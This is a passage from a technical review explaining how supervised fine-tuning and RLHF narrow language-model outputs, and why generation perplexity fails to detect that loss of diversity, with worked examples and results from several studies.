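Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed this with human text in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*. They trained several models for 20 passes over 2,000 short extracts, mostly from fiction. On unseen text, the average entropy of Llama 3.1 8B's next-token predictions fell from 3.47 to 1.46, and the average probability of its top token rose from 48% to 74%. Perplexity on the same text rose from 13.1 to 103, because the model was now confident even when wrong. Their learning rate was 1e-6, a fiftieth of the rate in UniDetox's main runs.

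The same training improved the text that models wrote by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Untuned models tend to fall into loops under greedy decoding, but the tuned ones mostly did not. In the last 96 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B's longer outputs, the share of distinct tokens rose from 34.5% to 62.6%. Human judges rated 42.9% of its outputs at least as good as the original text, up from 25.6%. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) found that standard models set to the same low entropy did not reach this variety, so a lower temperature does not fully explain the effect. The variety increased only within a single text, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one token at each step will still write much the same text each time it gets the same prompt.

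Narrowing alone does not necessarily lower generation perplexity. In the six-token example, suppose repetition makes the model certain of one token, chosen at random according to the base probabilities, so that the token with probability 0.50 is chosen half the time. Averaged over many positions, the surprise under the base model is still 1.389 and the perplexity still 4.01, although the model has lost all its variety. Generation perplexity averages surprise using the model's own probabilities as weights, so random errors in those probabilities cancel out, but they do not cancel out in the chance that two outputs match, which depends on squared probabilities.

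Perplexity falls only if the model shifts towards tokens to which the scorer assigns high probability. This could explain why LLaMA2-7B lost 43% of its distinct-2 score under UniDetox while its perplexity fell by only 10%. The model may have narrowed mostly towards wordings fixed by chance, with only a slight preference for likely ones. Carlsson and colleagues found that chance does affect what a model learns, since training on the same texts in a different order produced noticeably different predictions.

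Shao and colleagues' method, HSPD, fits this account because it narrowed the outputs even more than UniDetox did but raised perplexity. LLaMA2-7B presumably assigned a lower probability to the rewritten hate speech than to GPT-2 XL's news prose.

### What the UniDetox ablations can separate

LLaMA2-7B lost much more diversity at the higher learning rate than at the lower one. The number of passes cannot explain the difference, because the higher-rate run made fewer of them (37.5, against 62.5). The higher rate made each step five times larger, so the model probably fitted the texts more closely. It would then have learned more of both the effects of the constraint and the chance features of a small sample, and this comparison cannot separate the two.

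Only one pair of runs has the same learning rate and number of steps but different text. One used plain GPT-2 samples and the other used UniDetox texts with the looser constraint, each for 25 passes. Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B kept more of their diversity with the UniDetox texts. At this setting, selecting tokens does not seem to have narrowed the outputs. It may even have helped keep them diverse, since drawing more evenly from the tokens that remain flattens the distribution.

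The run in which GPT-2 XL trained on its own plain samples gives more direct evidence that repeated training on the same samples matters. Perplexity fell from 17.28 to 15.71 and distinct-2 from 0.43 to 0.39. Training on an endless supply of fresh samples would not, on average, change the model, because it already assigns them the right probabilities. Training on the same few hundred samples 25 times does change it, because the model starts to fit the chance features of those samples. This run used neither the toxic copy nor the plausibility constraint, so repetition is the most likely cause of both falls, unless Lu and colleagues cut off unlikely tokens in some other way.

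Memorisation might also explain why two of OPT-6.7B's printed continuations match GPT-2 XL's word for word, since both models were trained on the same 640 texts and could have learned the same sentences. A copying error in the appendix is also possible. Carlsson and colleagues found little recitation in their own models, with fewer than 2% of outputs sharing more than ten consecutive tokens with the training data.

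All of this is inference from runs that Lu and colleagues designed for other purposes. The most direct test of the effect of repetition would replace the 640 texts with 24,000 different ones, each used once, and keep everything else the same.

### Likely text is not human-like text

Researchers knew well before UniDetox that the most likely text is often bad. For *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several sampling methods, then computed the passages' perplexity with the same model. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row.

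| Method | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| 40 likeliest tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Beam search extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. The two methods that aim for the most probable text had by far the lowest perplexities and the most repetition. Plain sampling picked so many unlikely tokens that the passages often became incoherent, and their perplexity under GPT-2 Large was higher than that of human text.

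Repetitive text has low perplexity because each occurrence of a phrase makes the next one more probable. Human text rarely keeps to the most probable words for long. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that the training objective is also to blame, because it produces models that give too much probability to repeats and common words.

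Holtzman and colleagues concluded that a good sampling method should match the perplexity of human text, not minimise it. Lu and colleagues give no perplexity for human continuations of the prompts in their UniDetox tests, so readers can't tell whether the fall in LLaMA2-7B's perplexity brought it closer to that of human text or took it further away.

A numerical error in masked diffusion language models later produced the same misleading improvement. These models start from a fully masked text and fill in the tokens over many steps. To choose a token, the software adds random noise to each candidate's log-probability and picks the candidate with the highest total. With exact arithmetic, this method selects each token with its assigned probability. But 32-bit numbers cannot represent values close enough to 1, which caps the noise at about 16.6, so the software picks very unlikely tokens too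 rarely.

*Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) measured the effect in a single trained model. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit sampling raised its generation perplexity from 31.24 to 126.11 and the entropy of the tokens within each text from 5.17 to 5.66. Imposing the 32-bit cap on 64-bit numbers brought back the lower scores, which confirmed that the cap was the cause. Ordinary models that write one token at a time had no noticeable problem, so the error does not affect the detoxification results.

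*Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) points out that the error acts like min-p sampling, which, like the plausibility constraint, discards tokens far less likely than the most likely token. When the paper applied min-p deliberately and raised the cutoff, generation perplexity dropped to "suspiciously low values" and the samples became repetitive. Later work adjusts for this problem. *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* (2025) reports both 32-bit and 64-bit results. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 64-bit sampling and also raises its own model's sampling temperature until the entropy is comparable with that of competing models.

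### The loss of rare text

Training on a model's output also removes rare material, even without a constraint. If one in a thousand of GPT-2 XL's outputs is a certain kind of text, a sample of 640 outputs has a 53% chance of containing none of it (0.999^640). When that happens, SFT moves probability from the missing kind to the kinds that are present.

The loss of variance grows when each new model trains on the output of the last. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard mathematical model of this process, in which each generation fits a normal distribution to n samples from the one before. The variance eventually shrinks to zero. If each generation instead adds its samples to a pool that still contains the original data, the expected variance settles at a fixed fraction of its starting value, about 98% for n = 100.

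Qiao and colleagues prove that selection can undo this protection. If each generation adds only the samples closest to some preferred target, the variance again shrinks to zero, even though the original data remain in the pool. The theorem does not predict UniDetox's results, because UniDetox trains for a single round and language models are much more complicated than normal distributions. But UniDetox shares two of the risk factors, since it selects its samples and mixes in no human text.

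### When likely training text helps

Training on likely text has the advantage of disturbing the model less. During SFT, the gradient on a training token's logit is proportional in size to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The gradient is therefore 19 times as large for a token with probability 0.05 as for one with probability 0.95.

Wu and colleagues reduced forgetting by training only on tokens the model already found likely. Before fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on the MBPP programming problems, they masked every token in the reference answers to which the model gave a probability below about 0.4. Across the models they studied, masking removed roughly 20% to 24% of the tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on other tasks by an average of 34.7%, while fine-tuning with the mask reduced it by 0.2%. Accuracy on MBPP rose by 3.2% with the mask and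 fell by 2.2% without it. They attribute the benefit to smaller changes in the model's weights. However, they measured accuracy, which a model can keep even as its answers become more alike.

Likely training text can also make safety training last longer. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, compared fixed refusals with natural answers that explain why a particular request is harmful. They then fine-tuned the models further on harmless data and tested them with harmful requests. In Mistral-7B, the natural answers led to fewer harmful responses both before and after the further training:

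| Safety training text | Harmful responses after safety training | After further fine-tuning | Base model's perplexity on the safety-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% | 30.0 |
| Natural answers | 10.5% | 70.1% | 2.8 |

Neither version lasted well, but the natural answers did somewhat better. Fixed refusals also combine low diversity with high perplexity, because the model gives the same short reply to every harmful request and the base model assigns that reply a low probability. In a separate measurement on Llama-3-8B, a fixed refusal produced a gradient eight times as large as natural answers did.

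Zhang and colleagues found that safety generally lasted longer when perplexity was lower, but there were exceptions. In Qwen2.5-7B, one variant of the safety data had a lower perplexity than the natural answers (2.33 against 2.52), but the model trained on it gave more harmful responses after further fine-tuning (73.8% against 58.7%). They also note that their gradient measurements do not separate the effect of the text's likelihood from the effects of its length or its connection to the request.

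### When SFT restores diversity

SFT can make a model's answers more varied rather than less. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large opinion surveys. They measured how often two people from the same demographic group gave the same answer to a question, and how often two answers from a model matched when it was prompted to answer as a member of that group. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did, going by the median for each survey. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four came within 10% of the human rate on all three surveys.

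Training on a small dataset sometimes moved a model further from the human rate. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started at 0.99 times the human rate on the US General Social Survey. That ratio rose to 2.22 after training on a small number of examples, then returned to about 1 as the training set grew.

They repeated the test with programs that people had written to solve coding problems, measuring how similar the programs' structures were. Before fine-tuning, two models wrote programs that were more alike than the human ones, and two wrote programs that were more varied. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

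Their explanation starts from the chance that two answers match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible answers. Let p(x) be the target probability of answer x and b(x) the average error in the fitted probability over many training runs. The expected chance of a match is then

Σ p(x)² + variance between runs + Σ b(x)² + 2 Σ p(x) b(x)

The variance and the squared errors can only make a model more repetitive. The last term can have either sign, so a fine-tuned model can also end up too varied. In an experiment with an artificial language and only 500 training sequences, the variance between runs was about 3.9 times the language's own chance of a match. This kind of random narrowing changes the squared probabilities but not the average surprise, so generation perplexity does not detect it.

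Skobelev and colleagues prove that the model's chance of a match differs from the target's by at most √D(P‖Q), however these errors arise. The proof treats two independent answers as a single draw from a distribution over pairs. Because the answers are independent, the KL divergence between the two pair distributions is 2D(P‖Q). By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most the square root of half their KL divergence. Applying this to the event that the two answers match gives the bound √D(P‖Q).

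The limit is weak for long texts because D(P‖Q) adds up over all the tokens. An excess of 0.01 nats per token puts held-out perplexity only about 1% above the lowest possible value. Over 100 tokens, that excess totals 1 nat and the limit is √1 = 1, which rules out nothing because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. For the 20-token continuations in the UniDetox test, an excess of 0.05 nats per token is enough to reach the same total.

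In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) found that ordinary SFT usually narrows outputs. They fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers, and measured overlap between outputs with Self-BLEU, which is higher when the outputs share more phrases. For short stories, Llama 3.1 8B's Self-BLEU rose from 11.5 to 22.6, while the quality rating from a language-model judge rose from 3.5 to 4.7 out of 5. Diversity fell in every model on both of their writing tests, except in Qwen-3-8B on short stories.

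They attribute the rise in perplexity to forgetting and to the neglect of rare patterns in the training data. As evidence, they show that Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity on short stories, which was 11.5 before fine-tuning, rose only to 14.3 with a loss function that gives more weight to poorly predicted tokens. It stayed at 11.5 with a loss function designed to reduce forgetting.

The two studies need not conflict. Skobelev and colleagues compare a model's variety with that of the people whose answers it trains on, while Klypa and Cherednichenko compare it with the base model's. The data also differ. A language model wrote Alpaca's answers, and each instruction has only one, so the data contain little of the variety that many people would give to the same question. UniDetox differs even more from the survey experiments in which SFT restored diversity. It makes 37 training passes over texts from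 a single model, whereas the survey experiments made at most three passes over thousands of human answers.

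## Why does RLHF reduce entropy and diversity?

RLHF trains a model to produce high-scoring answers, and the distribution that maximises its objective can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in probability. Human raters also seem to prefer familiar wording, which pushes the model towards text to which it already assigned high probability. This preference lowers both generation perplexity and diversity. In theory, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model should limit the loss of diversity, but in the main controlled experiment it made the outputs less varied.

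### The distribution that RLHF aims for

RLHF starts from a fixed reference model, usually the model after SFT. For a given prompt, let P_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, Q(y) the probability under the model in training, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

J(Q) = Σ Q(y) r(y) − β D(Q‖P_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the model samples. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets its strength. The best possible Q is

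Q*(y) = P_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking the logarithm of Q(y)/Q*(y) and averaging over answers from Q gives D(Q‖Q*) = ln Z − J(Q)/β, which rearranges to

J(Q) = β ln Z − β D(Q‖Q*)

Z does not depend on Q, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. J is therefore highest when Q equals Q*.

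Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and shows how reward changes the odds between them:

Q*(a)/Q*(b) = P_ref(a)/P_ref(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

The odds are multiplied by e raised to the reward gap divided by β. A gap of 0.1 therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.1 when β is 1, 7.4 when β is 0.05, and 22,000 when β is 0.01.

The table shows the optimum for the four-continuation example when one continuation gets a reward 0.1 higher than the other three. The base model is the reference model, and β is 0.05. The effective number of outputs is 1 divided by the chance that two independently sampled outputs match, so it would be 4 for four equally likely outputs.

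| Rewarded continuation | A | B | C | D | Effective number of outputs | Generation perplexity | Held-out perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.33 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| A, the likeliest | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.42 | 2.77 | 5.75 |
| D, the least likely | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 3.21 | 5.36 | 4.83 |

Rewarding A removes most of the variety and lowers generation perplexity, while rewarding D barely changes the variety and raises generation perplexity. With a much larger reward for D, the model would lose nearly all its variety and answer D almost every time, yet its generation perplexity would approach 10, nearly three times its starting value.

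RLHF therefore does not inherently lower generation perplexity. If the reward is weak relative to β, generation perplexity falls when higher-reward answers tend to be more probable under the reference model, and rises when they tend to be less probable.

### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human preferences do favour likely answers. By typicality bias they mean a tendency of raters to prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. They cite research in psychology which found, for example, that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed statements to be truer. They model the reward as

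r(y) = r_true(y) + w ln P_ref(y)

where r_true(y) is the real usefulness of the answer and w is the strength of the bias. (Their version also has a noise term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

Q*(y) ∝ P_ref(y)^γ × exp( r_true(y)/β ), where γ = 1 + w/β

If several answers are equally useful, the exponential is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on P_ref(y)^γ. Any positive typicality bias makes γ greater than 1, which further favours the answers that were already likelier under the reference model. Many prompts, such as requests for a joke or a story, have large groups of equally good answers, and typicality then determines which of them are more probable.

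When w equals β, γ is 2. Squaring the four probabilities in the example and rescaling them gives 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. Generation perplexity falls from 3.60 to 3.13 and the effective number of outputs from 3.33 to 2.54, while held-out perplexity rises from 3.60 to 3.88. Even though the raters' only preference is for familiarity, the result is the same as sampling the base model at half its usual temperature.

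To measure the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the answer with the higher log-probability per token under a base model was also rated more helpful. The estimate of w was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when its relative likelihood was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. The estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49 when they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

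These results show that more probable answers get higher ratings, but they don't show that familiarity is the reason. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one that is equally correct, and its higher rating would then be included in the estimate of bias.

The estimates also cannot go straight into the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while *Verbalized Sampling* estimates w from the average per token. For an answer of N tokens, the matching formula is γ = 1 + w/(βN). With w at 0.57 and β at 0.05, γ is 2.1 for a ten-token answer and 1.1 for a hundred-token answer. Without the correction, it would be 12.4, enough to put 97% of the probability on continuation A. Typicality bias of the measured size could therefore make short answers much less diverse at this β, but would have a mild effect on long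 ones unless β were much smaller. At a β of 0.001, γ for a hundred-token answer would be 6.7.

A second test covered more data with fewer controls. Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and checked how often five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, against 50% by chance. The test did not match the answers in each pair for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people supplied the preferences in one dataset.

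Skobelev and colleagues point out that typicality bias does not shrink as the dataset grows, unlike the random errors that narrow a model during SFT on a small dataset. A reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would learn their bias too.

### Verbalized sampling

*Verbalized Sampling* describes a prompting method of the same name, in which the user asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives its most likely reply to any prompt, and that reply is a stock joke when the user asks for one joke but a varied list when the user asks for a distribution.

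Zhang, Yu and colleagues scored diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between answers. They measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the answers' meaning. The table gives percentages averaged across the models they tested.

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
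| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Most of the gain came from asking for a list. For jokes, the probabilities added less than 4 points to a gain of nearly 29. On a 100-point scale, another language model scored the quality of poems and jokes about 1 point lower than with single requests, and stories about 3 points lower.

Asking for probabilities helped more when the aim was to recover an uneven distribution. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to name US states and compared its answers with an estimate of how often each state appears in pretraining data. The KL divergence between the two was 0.54 with single requests, 0.44 with plain lists and 0.14 with lists that included probabilities. Sampling evenly from a complete list makes every state equally common, and the stated probabilities correct for that.

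*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no such advantage when the goal was to cover as many valid answers as possible. On simple questions with up to 100 answers each, a plain request for all the answers reached 92.8% coverage with GPT-4o, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized-sampling prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

Both results suggest that aligned models keep much of their variety but don't show it when the prompt asks for a single answer. An experiment with Tulu 3, a model family with public checkpoints from each training stage, suggests the same. When the prompt asked for a single answer, diversity fell from 22.5% in the 70-billion-parameter base model to 5.3% after SFT and DPO. With verbalized sampling, the model after DPO still scored about 15%. Part of the drop came during SFT, before the model had seen any preference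 data, so typicality bias in the preferences cannot explain all of it.

### Does the objective itself cause collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, whichever algorithm optimises it. They say the optimum is concentrated in common settings, so even perfect training would produce a narrow model. These settings are a small β (the weight on the KL penalty) and verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and gives every correct one the same reward.

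They give two reasons. First, the exponential in the formula magnifies differences in reward. With β at 0.001, their example of weak regularisation, even a small reward gap leaves effectively one answer. Second, when two correct answers have equal rewards, the exponential cancels and the odds between them stay as they were in the reference model. If one correct solution is a thousand times likelier than another in the reference model, the optimum has the same ratio, and lowering β doesn't help the rarer solution.

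The second reason explains why training fails to broaden a model, but not why it would narrow one. Suppose that A, B and C are correct in the four-continuation example and D is wrong. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22 for the correct answers and zero for D. The effective number of outputs falls from 3.33 to 2.79, entirely because D is eliminated. Dymetman proves that, in general, the optimum for a right-or-wrong reward approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, which he calls the filtered model.

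*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula, that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". If the reference model gives every answer some probability, then so does Q*, because the exponential is always positive.

The mathematics is correct, but it rules out very little. The support of a distribution is the set of continuations with a probability above zero, while entropy depends on how large those probabilities are. In the example, if A earns a reward 1 higher than the others and β is 0.05, the odds in favour of A grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The distribution still has full support because all four continuations keep a positive probability, but it has almost no entropy because B, C and D together have about three chances in a billion. Language models also assign some probability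 to every token by construction, with or without a KL penalty, so full support does not distinguish a varied model from a collapsed one.

Dymetman offers a different explanation for collapse under right-or-wrong rewards, where the ideal optimum is still varied. A real model can usually only approximate the filtered model. When β is small, an approximation's score under the objective depends almost entirely on how often it is correct, and hardly at all on how many correct answers it covers.

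His toy example has five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate distribution almost keeps the reference model's proportions among the correct answers but is wrong 7% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single correct answer and is wrong 2% of the time. By his formula, the varied candidate scores higher only when β is above about 0.064. At a β of 0.05, training limited to these two candidates would therefore favour the narrow one, even though the unreachable ideal is close to the varied one.

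Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one slows the concentration but does not stop it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives how large the reward gap must be before one strategy takes nearly all the probability under a forward penalty. For an answer to go from 40% to 99.9% probability, the gap must be about 600β if all the other answers earn the same lower reward. Under the usual reverse penalty, about 7.3β is enough. With β at 0.05, those gaps are 30 and 0.37. GX-Chen and colleagues also warn that the usual description of forward KL as mode-covering does not apply here, because changing the penalty also changes the target distribution.

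Two proposals change the reward instead. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the reference model found unlikely, by just enough to make all good answers equally probable at the optimum. In their experiments with language models and a model that designs molecules, this increased diversity without lowering quality. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so an outcome earns less as it becomes more common. Without a KL penalty, the resulting distribution is proportional to reward, so an answer that scores twice as well appears twice as often. The paper argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to do so.

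### Early reports and the first controlled study

The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse spread partly because of a mistake. In 2022 a pseudonymous researcher, janus, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a collection of observations about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The model gave nearly the same reply each time it was prompted with "are bugs real?", often assigning more than 99% probability to a single token. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the base model's answers were spread fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely.

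Janus attributed the collapse in text-davinci-002 to RLHF, then added a correction after several sources reported that OpenAI had not trained the model that way. OpenAI had described its method only as "similar but slightly different". The observations still show that some form of training on human feedback data can produce collapse, but they are not evidence about RLHF itself.

They also fit poorly with typicality bias as the only cause. A power transform keeps the base model's ranking of answers and exaggerates it, but text-davinci-002's top numbers were mostly unrelated to the base model's. Janus also couldn't restore the variety by raising the sampling temperature. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense.

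Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT on about 120,000 posts with summaries and then with RLHF, using about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. The main experiments used LLaMA 7B with β = 0.05, and a second set used OPT models of five sizes.

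For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries at the ordinary temperature and measured diversity in three ways. The first was a version of distinct-n that corrects for length and averages over sequences of one to five words. The second was 1 minus the average similarity of sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). The third used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and counted contradictions as diversity. They then repeated the measurements on sets of summaries with one from each post.

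The table shows the results for the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters, averaged over three ways of splitting the data.

| Measure | Same post, SFT | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Difference in meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction score | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

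Sixteen copies of one summary would score roughly 1/16, or 0.06, on the first measure. After RLHF, the model was therefore writing almost the same summary of a post every time. Its summaries of different posts remained as varied as before, so a measure that takes one output per prompt would not have shown the loss of diversity.

LLaMA 7B showed a similar pattern. Its diversity for the same post was much lower on the first two measures, and its diversity across posts dropped less. The contradiction score did not differ meaningfully. Kirk and colleagues interpret the drop across posts as evidence that RLHF pulls a model towards one style whatever the input. The OPT results only partly support this, because the drop was clear in the smallest model and absent in the largest.

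Kirk and colleagues initially found no meaningful difference in diversity between the SFT and RLHF models on their second task, following instructions. They suspect the problem is their diversity measures, which suit short outputs, whereas RLHF models write longer answers. The baseline may also matter. They used existing AlpacaFarm models, and the SFT model was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model. If those answers were already uniform in style, RLHF would have had less variety to remove.

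GPT-4 judged the RLHF models' outputs better than the SFT models' on both tasks, including on inputs unlike the training data. Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 answers from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This produced better summaries than RLHF did, and by the first two measures they were at least as varied across posts as the SFT model's. The reward model's scores alone therefore do not explain the drop in diversity across posts.

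When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the weight on the KL penalty, the summaries unexpectedly became less diverse and generally worse. In the formula for the optimum, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, which should preserve more of its variety. Kirk and colleagues don't explain the result. The formula describes the best possible distribution, and a model with 80% of its layers frozen, trained for a limited number of steps, may end up far from it. Whatever the cause, the optimum doesn't reliably predict what a particular training run will produce.

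### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Much of the work since 2025 studies models that learn to solve problems with checkable answers. The reward comes from a program instead of a model of human taste, so typicality bias among raters plays no part, but diversity still falls. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a frequent pattern in which accuracy on a single attempt rises while pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, falls. Dymetman notes that for large k, pass@k is sometimes lower than the base model's.

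Concentrating a model's probability on fewer answers can raise its accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its accuracy over many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 30% of attempts. Its single-attempt accuracy is 30%, and with ten attempts it solves each problem 97% of the time. After training, it always solves the first problem and never the second. Its single-attempt accuracy has risen to 50%, but its accuracy with ten attempts has fallen from 97% to 50%.

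Some developers drop the KL penalty for this kind of training, arguing that it limits long chains of reasoning. Dymetman points out that the objective then gives the same score to every model that is always correct, whether the model repeats one correct answer or produces every correct answer in the same proportions as the original model. Which of these models results depends on the details of training.

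Low entropy can be useful when the only goal is a correct answer. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties while training the small base model Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics. Reverse KL gave better results, although the usual advice is to prefer forward KL for its wider coverage. The paper suggests that forward KL probably kept entropy higher than was useful for mathematical reasoning. A maths problem typically has one final answer, and variety in the working helps only if it leads to more correct solutions.

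### What happens to held-out perplexity?

RLHF can only raise perplexity on text sampled from the reference model. The tuned model's log-perplexity on that text is H(P_ref) + D(P_ref‖Q), where H(P_ref) is the reference model's entropy and D(P_ref‖Q) is the KL divergence between the reference distribution and the tuned model's distribution Q. The divergence is zero before training and positive after any change to the distribution.

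*ARMOR* (2026) tracked that second term, the forward KL divergence, during reinforcement learning of language models, along with the reverse divergence, which the penalty controls. Increasing β sharply reduced the reverse divergence, but the forward divergence fell much more slowly and remained far larger. The paper's explanation is that training drops some of the reference model's ways of reasoning, which the forward divergence penalises far more heavily than the reverse divergence does. A small KL penalty at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that a model can still predict text it no longer generates.

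Perplexity on human text need not rise, because the reference model predicts that text imperfectly and training could in principle improve its predictions. If the reference model already predicts the relevant human text about as well as it can, as in the four-continuation example, any change to its predictions raises held-out perplexity. *ARMOR*'s measurements make a rise after RLHF plausible but do not establish one, because they use model-written rather than human text.

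Held-out and generation perplexity can move in the same direction. In the example, both rose when the reward favoured D, but they moved in opposite directions when it favoured A or typical text in general. LLaMA2-7B-chat's low generation perplexity is consistent with training that favours likely text, but we can't tell from it how well the chat model predicts human writing.

A rise in held-out perplexity would not necessarily mean that RLHF had erased knowledge, either. Lambert discusses evidence that reinforcement learning makes models forget less than SFT does, although its reverse KL objective might seem more likely to discard old abilities. In the proposed explanation, a model has one cluster of outputs for an old skill and another for a new one. SFT makes the model cover all the new training text, which takes probability from the old cluster. Reinforcement learning trains on answers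 the model already samples, so it can move the new cluster towards higher reward and leave the old one alone.

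## Which fluency measures show damage that perplexity misses?

Generation perplexity misses several kinds of damage, and no single measure detects them all. Held-out perplexity, if computed separately for each dialect and language, shows which ones a model has become worse at predicting. Measures that compare a set of outputs with a set of human texts show when the outputs have become too alike. Readers recognise loops and irrelevant answers, but they judge one text at a time, so they can approve of a model that always writes the same good answer.

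### Faults of generation perplexity

Repeating a phrase usually makes a text worse and lowers its perplexity. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. They then repeated the last few tokens of each passage and scored it again.

| Change | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
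|---|---|---|
| None | 412.0 | – |
| Last token repeated once | 235.4 | 70.2% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 35.7 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

Each further repetition lowers perplexity because it adds tokens to the average but almost no surprise. An 87-token passage with a perplexity of 100 has a total surprise of about 400 nats. If the passage gains 120 tokens that the scorer predicts with near certainty, the total stays at about 400 nats but is averaged over 207 tokens, so perplexity falls to 6.9.

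The table's second row also shows a problem with averages. A single repeated token raised the perplexity of 70% of the passages, as it should, yet the average perplexity nearly halved. Wang and colleagues averaged the perplexities of the individual passages, so a few passages with huge values presumably dominated the average (the standard deviation was 3,546).

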